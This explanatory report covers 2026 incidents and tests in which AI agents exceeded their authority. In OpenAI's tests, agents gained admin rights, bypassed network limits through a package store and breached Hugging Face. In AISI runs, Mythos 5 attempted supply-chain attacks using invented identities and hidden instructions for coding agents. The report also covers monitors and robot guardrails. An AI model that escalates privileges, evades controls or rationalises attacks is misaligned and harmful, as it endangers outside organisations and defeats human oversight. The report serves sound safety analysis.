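Unlike George Kurtz's unconfirmed story, OpenAI's report documents several instances of agents gaining write access to policies, with dates and consequences. None of the agents started with that access. They got it through flaws in a service OpenAI had given them for installing packages, so a list of their official permissions would not have revealed the danger.

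Training may have encouraged this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent discovered that its browser had more permissions than intended, used them to make itself an administrator, and changed the timestamp. It received a reward for completing the task. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model.

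### Shared infrastructure and impossible tasks

OpenAI had blocked direct connections from each sandbox to the internet. But Artifactory had internet access so that it could fetch packages, and the agents could get it to make requests on their behalf. Artifactory also created a second risk, because one agent could leave something there for another to find.

The two risks need different remedies. Giving each agent its own package store stops the agents from communicating through a shared one, and loading the packages in advance removes the need for an internet connection.

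| Package store | Can agents use it to communicate? | Can it provide a route to the internet? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared and online | Yes | Yes |
| Shared and offline | Yes, unless agents cannot write to it | No |
| One per agent, online | No | Yes |
| One per agent, offline | No | No |

The last option is the safest, but somebody has to predict which packages each agent will need. If the prediction is wrong, the agent may be unable to complete its task. The trouble at OpenAI started with tasks that agents could not complete. An agent that needed a file it could not reach posted the first note on the message board on 12 May.

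Impossible tasks also drove the attack in July. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. If they are right, models must have passed some of these tasks by unintended means, which a scorer that checks only the flag would not detect.

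A laboratory could remove tasks it knows to be impossible and give agents credit for correctly reporting that a task cannot be done. Agents would then have less reason to test their restrictions. The laboratory would still need to isolate them, because some tasks will always turn out to be harder than expected.

Shared systems also expose other people's work to an agent's mistakes. The agents' traffic made Artifactory unavailable on 4 July, and an agent later replaced a trusted item in the store with its own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the replacement. Agents in other laboratories' tests have also set up message boards. The next section covers tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google.

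### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents had run. High-risk research jobs now run in virtual machines, which isolate them better from the host computer, and behind two independent layers of network control. The jobs are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, but they can use a store of saved pages when a task needs it. OpenAI also added controls meant to stop a job or a compromised service from changing its own network limits. This is the most important change for policy write access, provided the agents cannot reach the accounts that manage those controls.

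The company also restricted access to the model. By 23 July it had shut down all jobs using models from the research model's family and locked away the files containing them, although it found one more copy on 29 July. It stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August.

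OpenAI now uses software to monitor the agents' reasoning during training and tests, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes. On 19 July, the first alert came at 12:03, agents were reading the stored secrets at 14:43, and OpenAI began to stop the test at 17:37. Under the new rule, staff would have been expected to pause the test by about 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before agents read the secrets.

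According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI improved the monitoring after studying this incident, so success on the same incident is weak evidence of how well it would handle a different one. It may also work less well if future models write less openly about their plans.

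OpenAI also reports that its agents attack infrastructure over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when they run with the instructions and software it uses in its commercial products. A reduction of that size would be valuable but might not have prevented the attack. If the number of agents that took part had fallen by the same factor, from 700 to about seven, those seven might still have been enough, because a single agent found the credentials that let the others in.

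OpenAI also sent notices to more than 100 organisations, though its August report names or describes only a few outside services that the agents used or entered. A notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent broke in, but it gives the recipient a reason to check its logs.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking for public statistics opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this after a delay, and the case later came up at a parliamentary hearing.

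OpenAI describes the Hugging Face attack as an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. The Medicare case began with an ordinary search for information, so tightening only the cyber tests would not have prevented it.

Whether the agent made a mistake or overreached depends on how the portal protected the files. If anyone who followed a link could open them, the agent may have had no sign that they were private, and the portal's access rules were at fault. If the agent had to get past a login or ignore a warning, it overreached. In both cases the portal's owner needed to know quickly, because only the owner could close the gap and check whether anyone else had used it.

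The delay also shows a weakness in relying on an agent's operator to report an incident. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and had cut off the agents a week before OpenAI contacted it about them. An organisation that doesn't notice an intrusion depends on the operator to discover and disclose it. The operator may not be monitoring the agent closely enough to know, and has little incentive to report quickly unless a law or contract requires it.

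## How often agents exceed their authority: the UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

After a test in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs (*Incident Report*). Most other accounts of overreach describe a single event and leave out how many similar runs went as intended.

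### The task and the settings

The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks, and ran seven models on them. Each agent had to break into a range and retrieve a protected piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), which makes one of the models, the prompt listed the networks that agents were allowed to attack and several systems they had to leave alone.

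Two settings differed from ordinary use. The institute gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the same kind of filter that OpenAI had turned off in its own test. The agents ran in virtual machines and did not break out of them. Unlike OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident, they already had internet access, so they didn't need to get past a network restriction.

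The prompt contained no instructions about what the agents could use the internet for. AISI writes that it had not thought them necessary for models with alignment training. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and lack of filters. AISI had accepted the same risk with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

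### Nineteen unsanctioned actions

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software the target is expected to use. Mythos 5 tried to get such code into a real open-source project. It invented identities to press the maintainer to accept the code, sent malicious files to real people, and planted hidden instructions for other coding agents. The technical report, as Willison reproduces it, suggests the agent mistook the project for part of the exercise.

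The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run. OpenAI says the agent used a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside services. It also made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code, but the set-up didn't work.

The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine, and staff stopped every run within an hour. Software that monitored the agents' actions in real time might have stopped the attack days earlier, but none was running.

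### What 10 runs in 122 can tell us

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could easily be higher or lower. The Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate the plausible range from a small count:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate (10/122), *n* is the number of runs (122), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 4.5% to 14.4%.

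An operator who plans ten runs may want to know the chance that at least one goes wrong. If each run had an 8.2% chance and none affected another, that would be

1 − (1 − 10/122)¹⁰ ≈ 57%

The two ends of the interval give 37% and 79%. But this calculation assumes that runs are alike and independent, and neither was true here.

The runs differed most obviously in the model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Rate | Chance of at least one in ten runs |
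|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 25% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The figures in the last column still depend on the assumption that runs of the same model are alike and independent. The zeros are also uncertain, since no cases in 44 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. The 57% figure is an average over the institute's mix of models, and would have been higher if the institute had run Mythos 5 more often.

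The prompts also varied. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope. This probably encouraged overreach, as the impossible tasks did at OpenAI. But it can't fully explain the overreach, because some agents that had the information they needed also went beyond the scope.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages, accounts and materials for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Even the run by GPT-5.6 Sol involved another agent's credential. If ten runs always succeeded or failed together, and 8.2% of such groups failed, the chance of at least one bad run in a group would be 8.2%, compared with 57% for ten independent runs. The actual dependence was weaker, but AISI's data don't show by how much. Dependence also makes the Wilson interval too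 narrow, because 122 connected runs contain less information than 122 independent ones.

The 8.2% figure does not carry over to ordinary deployments, where the rate is probably much lower, though these runs can't show by how much. The agents had instructions to attack computers, no cyber filters, and a task that was hard or seemed impossible. An agent that sorts invoices has much less reason to deceive a software maintainer, but it may have a credential for a company's production systems, so its overreach could do more damage. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

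### Did the model treat its targets as real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed they were, the attack resulted from a mistake about where the exercise ended. In August, AISI could not determine whether it had believed this. AISI researchers returned to the question in November by recreating the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

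Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary to save space. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tool results or asked it directly about the target.

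With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also added an instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. A 12% failure rate after an explicit prohibition is still high, though an instruction might have more effect in the prompt than in a summary.

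Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it cited the fact that the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding tools, although human programmers use such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the attack. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they didn't have enough information about Anthropic's training to test this.

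Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. This mismatch between answers and actions depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Even so, the result is consistent with the Hugging Face incident, where agents often noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on with it.

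Poor reasoning of this kind can also mislead a monitor that reads it, whereas a network block works regardless of the model's reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitoring software would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's stated reasons made its actions look acceptable.

### A simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

In September, AISI published a test designed to measure this behaviour safely. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal et al., 2026) compared Astra, OpenAI's new flagship model, with two earlier OpenAI models. A language model wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each five times with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. Most scenarios began with a summary of failed attempts to solve a cyber challenge. Another model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the output of every command,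 so the agents could not reach any real systems.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an out-of-scope project in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. These figures include only runs that reached the last stage of an attack. The share with any out-of-scope action was higher, because in some runs the agent created a fake identity but ran out of time before going further.

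These percentages can't be read as an update of the 8.2% from July, because the two tests differed in design:

| | July runs | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Measure hacking ability | Measure unsanctioned attacks |
| Internet | Real | Imitated by a model |
| Tasks | Two cyber ranges | 100 scenarios, written to make overreach likely |
| What counts | Any action outside the scope | An attempt to deliver malicious code |
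| Could agents affect one another? | Yes, through material left in public | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| Mythos 5 | 20.9% | 60% (November) |

The figure for Mythos 5 comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who later ran the test on eight models. In that version, Astra reached 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7%, close to the September results.

Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the prompt, "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope," in the ten scenarios where Astra had most often exceeded its scope in early testing. Attempts to deliver malicious code fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear limits in a prompt are therefore well worth writing, but they don't guarantee that an agent will follow them.

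In the same ten scenarios with the original wording, Astra also asked for approval to take a specific action in 82% of runs. No person was there to answer, and the software always replied, "Please proceed to the next step using your best judgement." Astra treated this as permission in 44% of runs, in some cases after stating that the message was probably automatic. The reply is a standard setting in software for running agents, so a company that uses it could end up with a log full of apparently approved requests that nobody had read. A safer default would treat the lack of an answer as a refusal, as YoloFS does.

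### How far the simulated results can be trusted

The main weakness of the simulated test is that a model may behave differently once it recognises that its surroundings are fake. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference in the two models' behaviour may therefore reflect how readily each detects a simulation. Souly and colleagues still consider the behaviour worrying because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as likely to be real, and because the attacks broke the rules of the exercise whether or not the targets existed.

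For newer Anthropic models, the measured rate may instead be too low. It fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. But these later models also recognised much more often that they were being tested, and models that do so generally hold back. Better training may have caused some of the fall, but Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations.

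OpenAI's own test ranked its models in the opposite order. OpenAI used lessons from the Hugging Face incident to design the test, which checks whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that result, while Astra's awareness of the simulation is a problem for AISI's result. One test may also have stated the scope more clearly than the other, which could matter a great deal if one sentence can remove most of Astra's attacks. Because the results differ so much, a company choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own tasks with its own instructions.

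### Test environments connected by mistake

AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose. In several other cases in 2026, a faulty set-up connected them by accident.

OpenAI describes an incident at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. The model's instructions were to attack a fictional target in a simulated environment without internet access. But the environment was online, and the target's invented name matched a real domain. The model broke into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular found no effect beyond the site's own data, though its audit was still under way when OpenAI published its account in August.

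Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. Help Net Security attributes this to a misconfiguration that left an outside tester's environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, adds that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In August, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing. Google also disclosed a broadly similar intrusion.

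In these cases an operator mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, and the model then entered the systems. Both contributed to the harm, but they need separate remedies. At Irregular, the model had been given false information about its network and a target with the right name, so a careful human tester might have made the same mistake. The operator could have prevented it by checking that the environment could not reach the internet, or by choosing a name ending in `.test`, which is reserved for testing and can't belong to a public website. Mythos 5's behaviour in the AISI simulation is harder to excuse, since it continued after seeing ample evidence that its target was real. Isolation would have prevented harm there too, but the model would still have tended to attack when a task seemed to require it.

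AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default. It is also building finer network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Its later test of OpenAI models on a simulated company network shows why the network controls matter most. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that another configuration error gave the models more access inside that network than the researchers had intended. The internet was off this time, so the error made the exercise easier but put no outsider at risk.

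### Incident counts and the missing denominator

Incident collections cover many more systems than one laboratory can test. METR's database held 44 cases by May 2026, while the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698, about 16 times as many. The gap reflects what each collection searched for and accepted as a case more than how agents behave.

The number of incidents depends on the unit used to count them. A database could record the AISI events as one incident because they came from one evaluation, as 10 because they involved 10 runs, or as 19 because AISI catalogued 19 actions. Similarly, if several laboratories used the same faulty environment at Irregular, their disclosures could count as one failure or several.

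A count can't be turned into a rate without the number of runs that produced it. Roughly,

listed cases = runs × rate of overreach × share noticed × share reported and accepted

Only the number of reported cases, 698, is public. Nobody has published the total number of runs across all companies and laboratories, so the totals used here are invented. If people noticed and reported every case, the rate would be about 7 in 100,000 for 10 million runs, or about 7 in 100 million for 10 billion runs. If only one case in 100 reached the list, both rates would be 100 times higher.

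The same problem affects trends. A collection may double in size over six months because agents became less reliable, because companies ran twice as many of them, or because journalists started looking for such stories. Severe cases are also overrepresented, as in the YoloFS researchers' collection of reports.

Databases are more useful for finding out what can go wrong. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios from recorded incidents, then measured the behaviour over a known number of runs. A laboratory or cloud provider could go further by publishing how many agent runs it hosted, by model and type of access, how many of them it found to include an unsanctioned action, and how it looked for such actions.

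## A Mars rover drives a route planned by a language model: Perseverance, December 2025

In December 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used Anthropic's language model Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance, a car-sized rover that has been exploring Mars since February 2021. Claude had much less authority than the agents in the UK tests, which sent their commands straight to live machines. Claude drafted the routes, and engineers checked and corrected them before sending anything to Mars.

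Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) calls these the first AI-planned drives on another world. Neither drive was unusually long. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had covered 411.7 metres in one Martian day, or sol, that June.

### From orbital images to rover commands

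Engineers called rover planners normally lay out each drive. They study the terrain and mark waypoints, fixed positions where the rover takes up a new set of instructions, usually no more than 100 metres apart. JPL's announcement and Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* together describe how the work went for sols 1707 and 1709:

1. Engineers collected data and experience from years of driving the rover and gave them to Claude Code.
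2. Claude analysed images from HiRISE, a high-resolution camera orbiting Mars, and slope data from digital elevation models, which are maps of the ground's height. It identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples.
3. It joined ten-metre segments into a continuous path with waypoints, then criticised its own draft and revised it.
4. It wrote the route as commands in Rover Markup Language, which dates from the mission of the earlier rovers Spirit and Opportunity.
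5. The engineers ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual replica of the rover. They checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the measurements and status values that a rover reports.
6. The engineers reviewed the route and made small changes.
7. JPL sent the commands through the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large radio antennas, and Perseverance carried them out.

According to Anthropic, one of the changes was at a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side, where the rover planners divided the route more finely than Claude had. Ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did.

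JPL's announcement mentions no corrections and says the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners", which can only describe the first draft. It also says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, which conflicts with Anthropic's account of the missing images. Anthropic's account is probably more accurate, because it is more specific and less favorable to its own product.

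### What each check could catch

The figure of 500,000 variables is a poor measure of how many hazards the simulation could find. JPL describes the simulation's purpose narrowly, as making sure that the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic adds that the simulation projected the rover's positions and predicted hazards, but those predictions depend on the terrain data. If an orbital image blurs a sand ripple and the simulated ground comes from the same image, the virtual rover will cross the spot without trouble and all the variables will look normal.

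HiRISE images show details down to about 25 centimetres at best (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025, *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*). The engineers' review added to what the simulation provided, partly because the engineers had images that Claude lacked.

Human planners with good images also misjudge terrain. In autumn 2024, they expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, which was moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. But the soil gave the wheels very little grip, and many drives ended early. The planners could have predicted this in simulation only if they had known how loose the soil was.

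During a drive, Perseverance relies on its own navigation system, AutoNav, which builds a map from stereo images, steers around obstacles between waypoints, and ends the drive if it finds no safe path. AutoNav assesses the ground mainly by its shape, but *Learning to Drive on Mars* (2026) notes that this doesn't fully capture the risk of slipping. The rover therefore also uses visual odometry, which compares successive images to measure how far it has actually moved.

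| Check | When | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twin | Before transmission | Hazards that are absent from the terrain data |
| Engineers' review | Before transmission | Ground that looks firm but is loose |
| AutoNav | During the drive | Slippery ground, and anything beyond the cameras' view |
| Visual odometry | During the drive | Slip that hasn't started yet, and all slip where the ground is too featureless to track |

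AutoNav's hazard avoidance is optional. JPL's animation of the 10 December drive shows the rover comparing several possible paths, which suggests that hazard avoidance was on. JPL published no similar animation for 8 December, but Maimone and colleagues list distances for each drive mode. Their figures show that, up to sol 1710, Perseverance had never driven more than 93.3 metres in a sol without checking the terrain ahead, or more than 39 metres in a mode that stops at obstacles without steering around them. The rover must therefore have used full hazard avoidance for at least 77 of the 210 metres it drove on 8 December.

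### Who could change the limits

Claude produced a file of commands, which had no effect until JPL's engineers had simulated, corrected and sent it. If the model had planned a dangerous shortcut, the rover could have followed it only if the engineers had accepted the plan. Claude Code had far more authority at DataTalks.Club, where it could act directly on the live infrastructure and deleted a database.

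JPL and Anthropic have not published a list of the systems that Claude Code could reach. The separation works only if the agent cannot use an account that can transmit commands and cannot edit the digital twin's settings or terrain data. If it could edit the digital twin, it could get a route to pass by changing the test.

The commands could also bypass the checks, because they can include the rover's safety settings. Planners on Earth mark keep-out zones, areas that the rover must avoid, and choose how it drives. In the "unguarded" mode, it follows the path from Earth and ignores its own hazard map. Perseverance had covered 23% of its distance this way by December 2025. JPL says the rover does more than 90% of its driving autonomously, but Verma and colleagues include in that figure unguarded drives in which the rover maps the terrain without using the map. Full hazard avoidance accounts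 for about 75% of the driving.

Planners sometimes have good reason to relax a check. In late 2024, the rover was crossing ground with so few visual features that visual odometry kept failing, and each failure could end the drive. For sol 1347, the planners switched off the standard protection and instead required one successful measurement every 20 metres. The ground had proved firm, and they knew the rover could free itself even if its wheels turned for 20 metres without moving it forward.

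A model allowed to write such a line has indirect policy write access. It could disable a protection to finish the drive, and the change would look much like one the planners had made. JPL describes Claude's contribution as waypoints, while Anthropic describes it as commands, so it is unclear whether the drafts included any safety settings. A cautious design would take only coordinates from the model and have separate software add the settings the planners chose. Reviewers would then not have to search the file for a changed limit.

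Changes to the navigation software go through a slower process. AutoNav was originally limited to slopes of 16 degrees or less, and for two months in 2024 the terrain was too steep or too rocky for it to drive, so engineers guided the rover by hand. They ran simulations before raising limits such as the one on slope, and prepared 14 changes to the driving software. Perseverance began using the new version in August 2025, but with some features disabled because the engineers had not finished testing them on Earth.

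### Time and staff

Checking every plan before the rover moves takes a lot of skilled work. Verma, a roboticist at JPL, said in 2022 that a three-sol plan has three times as many path segments to evaluate, and that the team must fit the extra writing and review into a single planning day. The planners must also allow for uncertainty about exactly where each autonomous drive will end.

The robotic operations team, which also runs the rover's arm and drill, has had up to 60 engineers. Maimone and colleagues report that 25 people left between September 2024 and December 2025, the equivalent of 53.2% of the team. Because of budget cuts, JPL replaced only 40% of them. A tool that speeds up planning would be especially useful to a team that has lost this many people.

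According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimate that Claude will halve the time needed for route planning. The accounts don't include planning times, so readers can't check this forecast. The percentage saved on a whole drive's preparation would also be smaller. In a hypothetical case where route planning takes two hours and simulation and review take four, halving the planning time would save one hour of the six, or about 17%.

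Anthropic counts less time spent on training as a further benefit, but JPL should be careful about cutting training. The planners who noticed the sand ripples had experience planning routes themselves, and people who mostly approve a model's drafts may get less practice at recognising bad ones.

### Why advance checking suits Mars

In December 2025, a signal took about 20 minutes to travel the 362 million kilometres from Earth to Mars. If the rover photographed a sand trap while driving at its average autonomous speed of 93 metres an hour, it would travel another 31 metres before the picture reached Earth, and 62 metres in total before a command to stop could arrive, even with constant radio contact.

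People cannot steer the rover from Earth, so they have to finish the plan before the drive begins, which lets them simulate and review all of it. The rover can wait safely while they do so, and the rocks and sand will probably be where they were the day before. The wait is also justified because a rover can get stuck permanently, as Spirit did in a sand trap in 2009.

A warehouse robot moving at 1.5 metres a second travels three metres in two seconds, while Perseverance covers about five centimetres. Somebody can also step into an aisle that was empty when the software simulated the route. An advance check could still reject a route that leads down a staircase, but even JPL doesn't rely on advance checking alone. The warehouse robot also needs checks that run while it moves, which the next section covers.

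Longer drives would weaken the advance check on Mars too. In JPL's announcement, Vandi Verma looks forward to drives of a kilometre or more. Ground-level images from the starting point may show little of such a route, so the reviewers would have to judge its far end from the same orbital images the model used. They could easily miss a hazard like the ripples they noticed in December, and the drive's safety would depend more on the rover's own checks.

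### Two drives and what followed

The two drives show that engineers can use a language model to help plan a real drive, but two drives are too few to show how reliable its routes are. A method that succeeded only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of drives fail, JPL would need about 299 drives without a failure, assuming the drives were independent and similar.

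Perseverance followed corrected versions of Claude's routes and could steer around obstacles itself, so the drives did not test Claude's planning alone. Nobody knows whether the rover would have got through the sandy corridor on Claude's original route.

JPL could learn much more without risking the rover by asking Claude to plan past drives and comparing its routes with what happened. *Learning to Drive on Mars* introduces a dataset that would help, with images, tilt and slip estimates from about 500 sols and 45 kilometres of driving. The data wouldn't show how slippery the ground was on paths the rover didn't take, so experienced planners would have to judge Claude's route where it differed from the rover's, preferably without knowing whether a person or a model had drawn it.

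JPL seems to have announced no further drives planned this way, and no other mission appears to have used the method in 2026. In August, *Perseverance has driven a marathon across Mars* (Brown, 2026) still cited the 2025 test as the example of AI-planned driving. In October, when Perseverance broke the distance record for any vehicle on another world, *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Sets Record With 45.22 Kilometres Driven on Mars* (Khaama Press) described AutoNav as choosing routes between waypoints that engineers on Earth had planned. JPL may be using Claude without publicising it, but only the two drives in December 2025 are publicly confirmed.

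Perseverance has another AI system, the On Board Planner, which makes scheduling decisions on the rover to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). It doesn't choose routes from orbital images.

*OWLS* (Ku, Tevere and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that gives a vision-language model a more direct role in driving. The model receives a description of ground that the rover can cross and scores every pixel of a camera image. The software turns the scores into a map of how fast the rover may drive at each point, then plans the quickest path. The researchers tested the system on a physical rover on Earth and on simulated Mars and Moon rovers over 200 computer-generated terrains. Two hundred simulated trials give a far better estimate of reliability than Perseverance's two drives, but only for terrain like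 that in the simulations. If a mission ran such a planner during a drive, the model's scores would affect the rover's movements before anyone on Earth could review them.

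## Keeping a language-model-controlled robot within its limits: RoboGuard and signed permissions

Engineers simulated and corrected the routes that Claude drafted for Perseverance before the rover moved. A robot that patrols an office or carries supplies through a hospital may need a new plan every few minutes, with people walking around it, so software has to do most of the checking. Some of it compares the robot's plans or movements with safety rules, and some limits which messages each component may send. If both fail, somebody nearby has to be able to stop the robot.

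### From a camera image to wheel speeds

Suppose an employee asks a ground robot to check whether the lights are off in the office and the storeroom. A typical robot would handle the request like this:

1. Perception software finds places and objects in the camera images and adds them to a map, which also shows how the places connect.
2. The language model receives the request, a text version of the map, and a list of commands that the robot can carry out, such as `goto(office)`.
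3. The model writes a plan, which is a sequence of these commands.
4. Navigation software works out a path for each command, and a controller turns the path into wheel speeds several times a second.
5. New images update the map, and the model can revise the plan.

A guard can check the request before planning starts, the finished plan, or each action just before the robot takes it. Some newer robots use a single model that turns images directly into movements without a written plan, so a guard can check only the request and the movements.

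The language model's own safety training is not a dependable limit. Barez (2026) reports in *AI robots can go rogue* that he and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to accept hazardous tasks.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Pappas and Hassani, 2025) describes RoboGuard, which checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The operator first gives RoboGuard general safety rules and a description of the robot. While the robot works, a second language model reads these rules and the current map, reasons about how the rules apply, and writes specific ones for the scene. This model doesn't receive the user's request, so a user cannot persuade it to drop a rule.

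It writes the specific rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. In this notation, G means "at every step", F means "at some step" and ¬ means "not". A rule that the robot must return to its charger at some point would be written F(goto(charger)).

In the example, suppose the map shows a chemical spill in the storeroom, and one general rule tells the robot to keep out of hazardous areas. The second model concludes that the storeroom is hazardous and writes

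G(¬goto(storeroom))

The planner, which is trying to check both sets of lights, proposes five commands:

| Step | Command | Does it satisfy the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `goto(hall)` | Yes |
| 2 | `goto(office)` | Yes |
| 3 | `inspect(office_lights)` | Yes |
| 4 | `goto(storeroom)` | No |
| 5 | `inspect(storeroom_lights)` | Yes, but the robot can't do it from outside |

An ordinary program makes this comparison. The smallest change that would make the plan safe is to drop steps 4 and 5 and still check the office. The journal version, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2026), describes RoboGuard as ensuring safety while departing as little as possible from what the user wanted. The published algorithm is cruder. It passes a plan unchanged if the plan satisfies the rules, and otherwise falls back on the safety rules alone. The robot would then stay out of the storeroom, but it might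 not check the office unless the planner proposed a new plan.

RoboGuard also depends on the map. If the camera missed the spill, the second model lacks the information it needs to write the rule, and the robot drives into the storeroom with a plan that passed every check. The rule in the example forbids the storeroom only as a destination, so `goto(office)` would satisfy it even if the shortest path to the office ran through the storeroom. The navigation software would therefore need to know about the forbidden area too.

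A planner that could edit the general rules would have write access to the policy, even though it could not influence the second model through the user's request.

### How much harm the guards prevent

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard with requests designed to make the planner do harm, such as hurting people or blocking an emergency exit. In simulation, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92.3% to 2.3%. On a real robot, it fell from 100% to zero. RoboGuard did not reduce the robot's performance on safe tasks. These rates apply to a robot under attack and don't measure how often an ordinary request would lead to danger.

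A later test by another group found much less protection. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, connected six guards in turn to the same simulated household robot, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner. They used 300 dangerous instructions, covering hazards such as fire, electric shock and poisoning, and five kinds of attack. One guard, from *RoboSafe* (2025), checks each action against the robot's recent history and the current scene. The table shows the results for five guards.

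| Guard | What it checks | Attacks that ended in harm | Time the guard took per safe task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 47.7% | None |
| AgentSpec | Each action, against fixed rules | 35.6% | Almost none |
| RoboGuard | The whole plan | 23.9% | 7.6 seconds |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, text only | The instruction | 20.1% | Under 1 second |
| MADRA | The instruction, through a debate between models | 13.4% | 9.7 seconds |
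| RoboSafe | Each action, with help from a model | 5.8% | 22.8 seconds |

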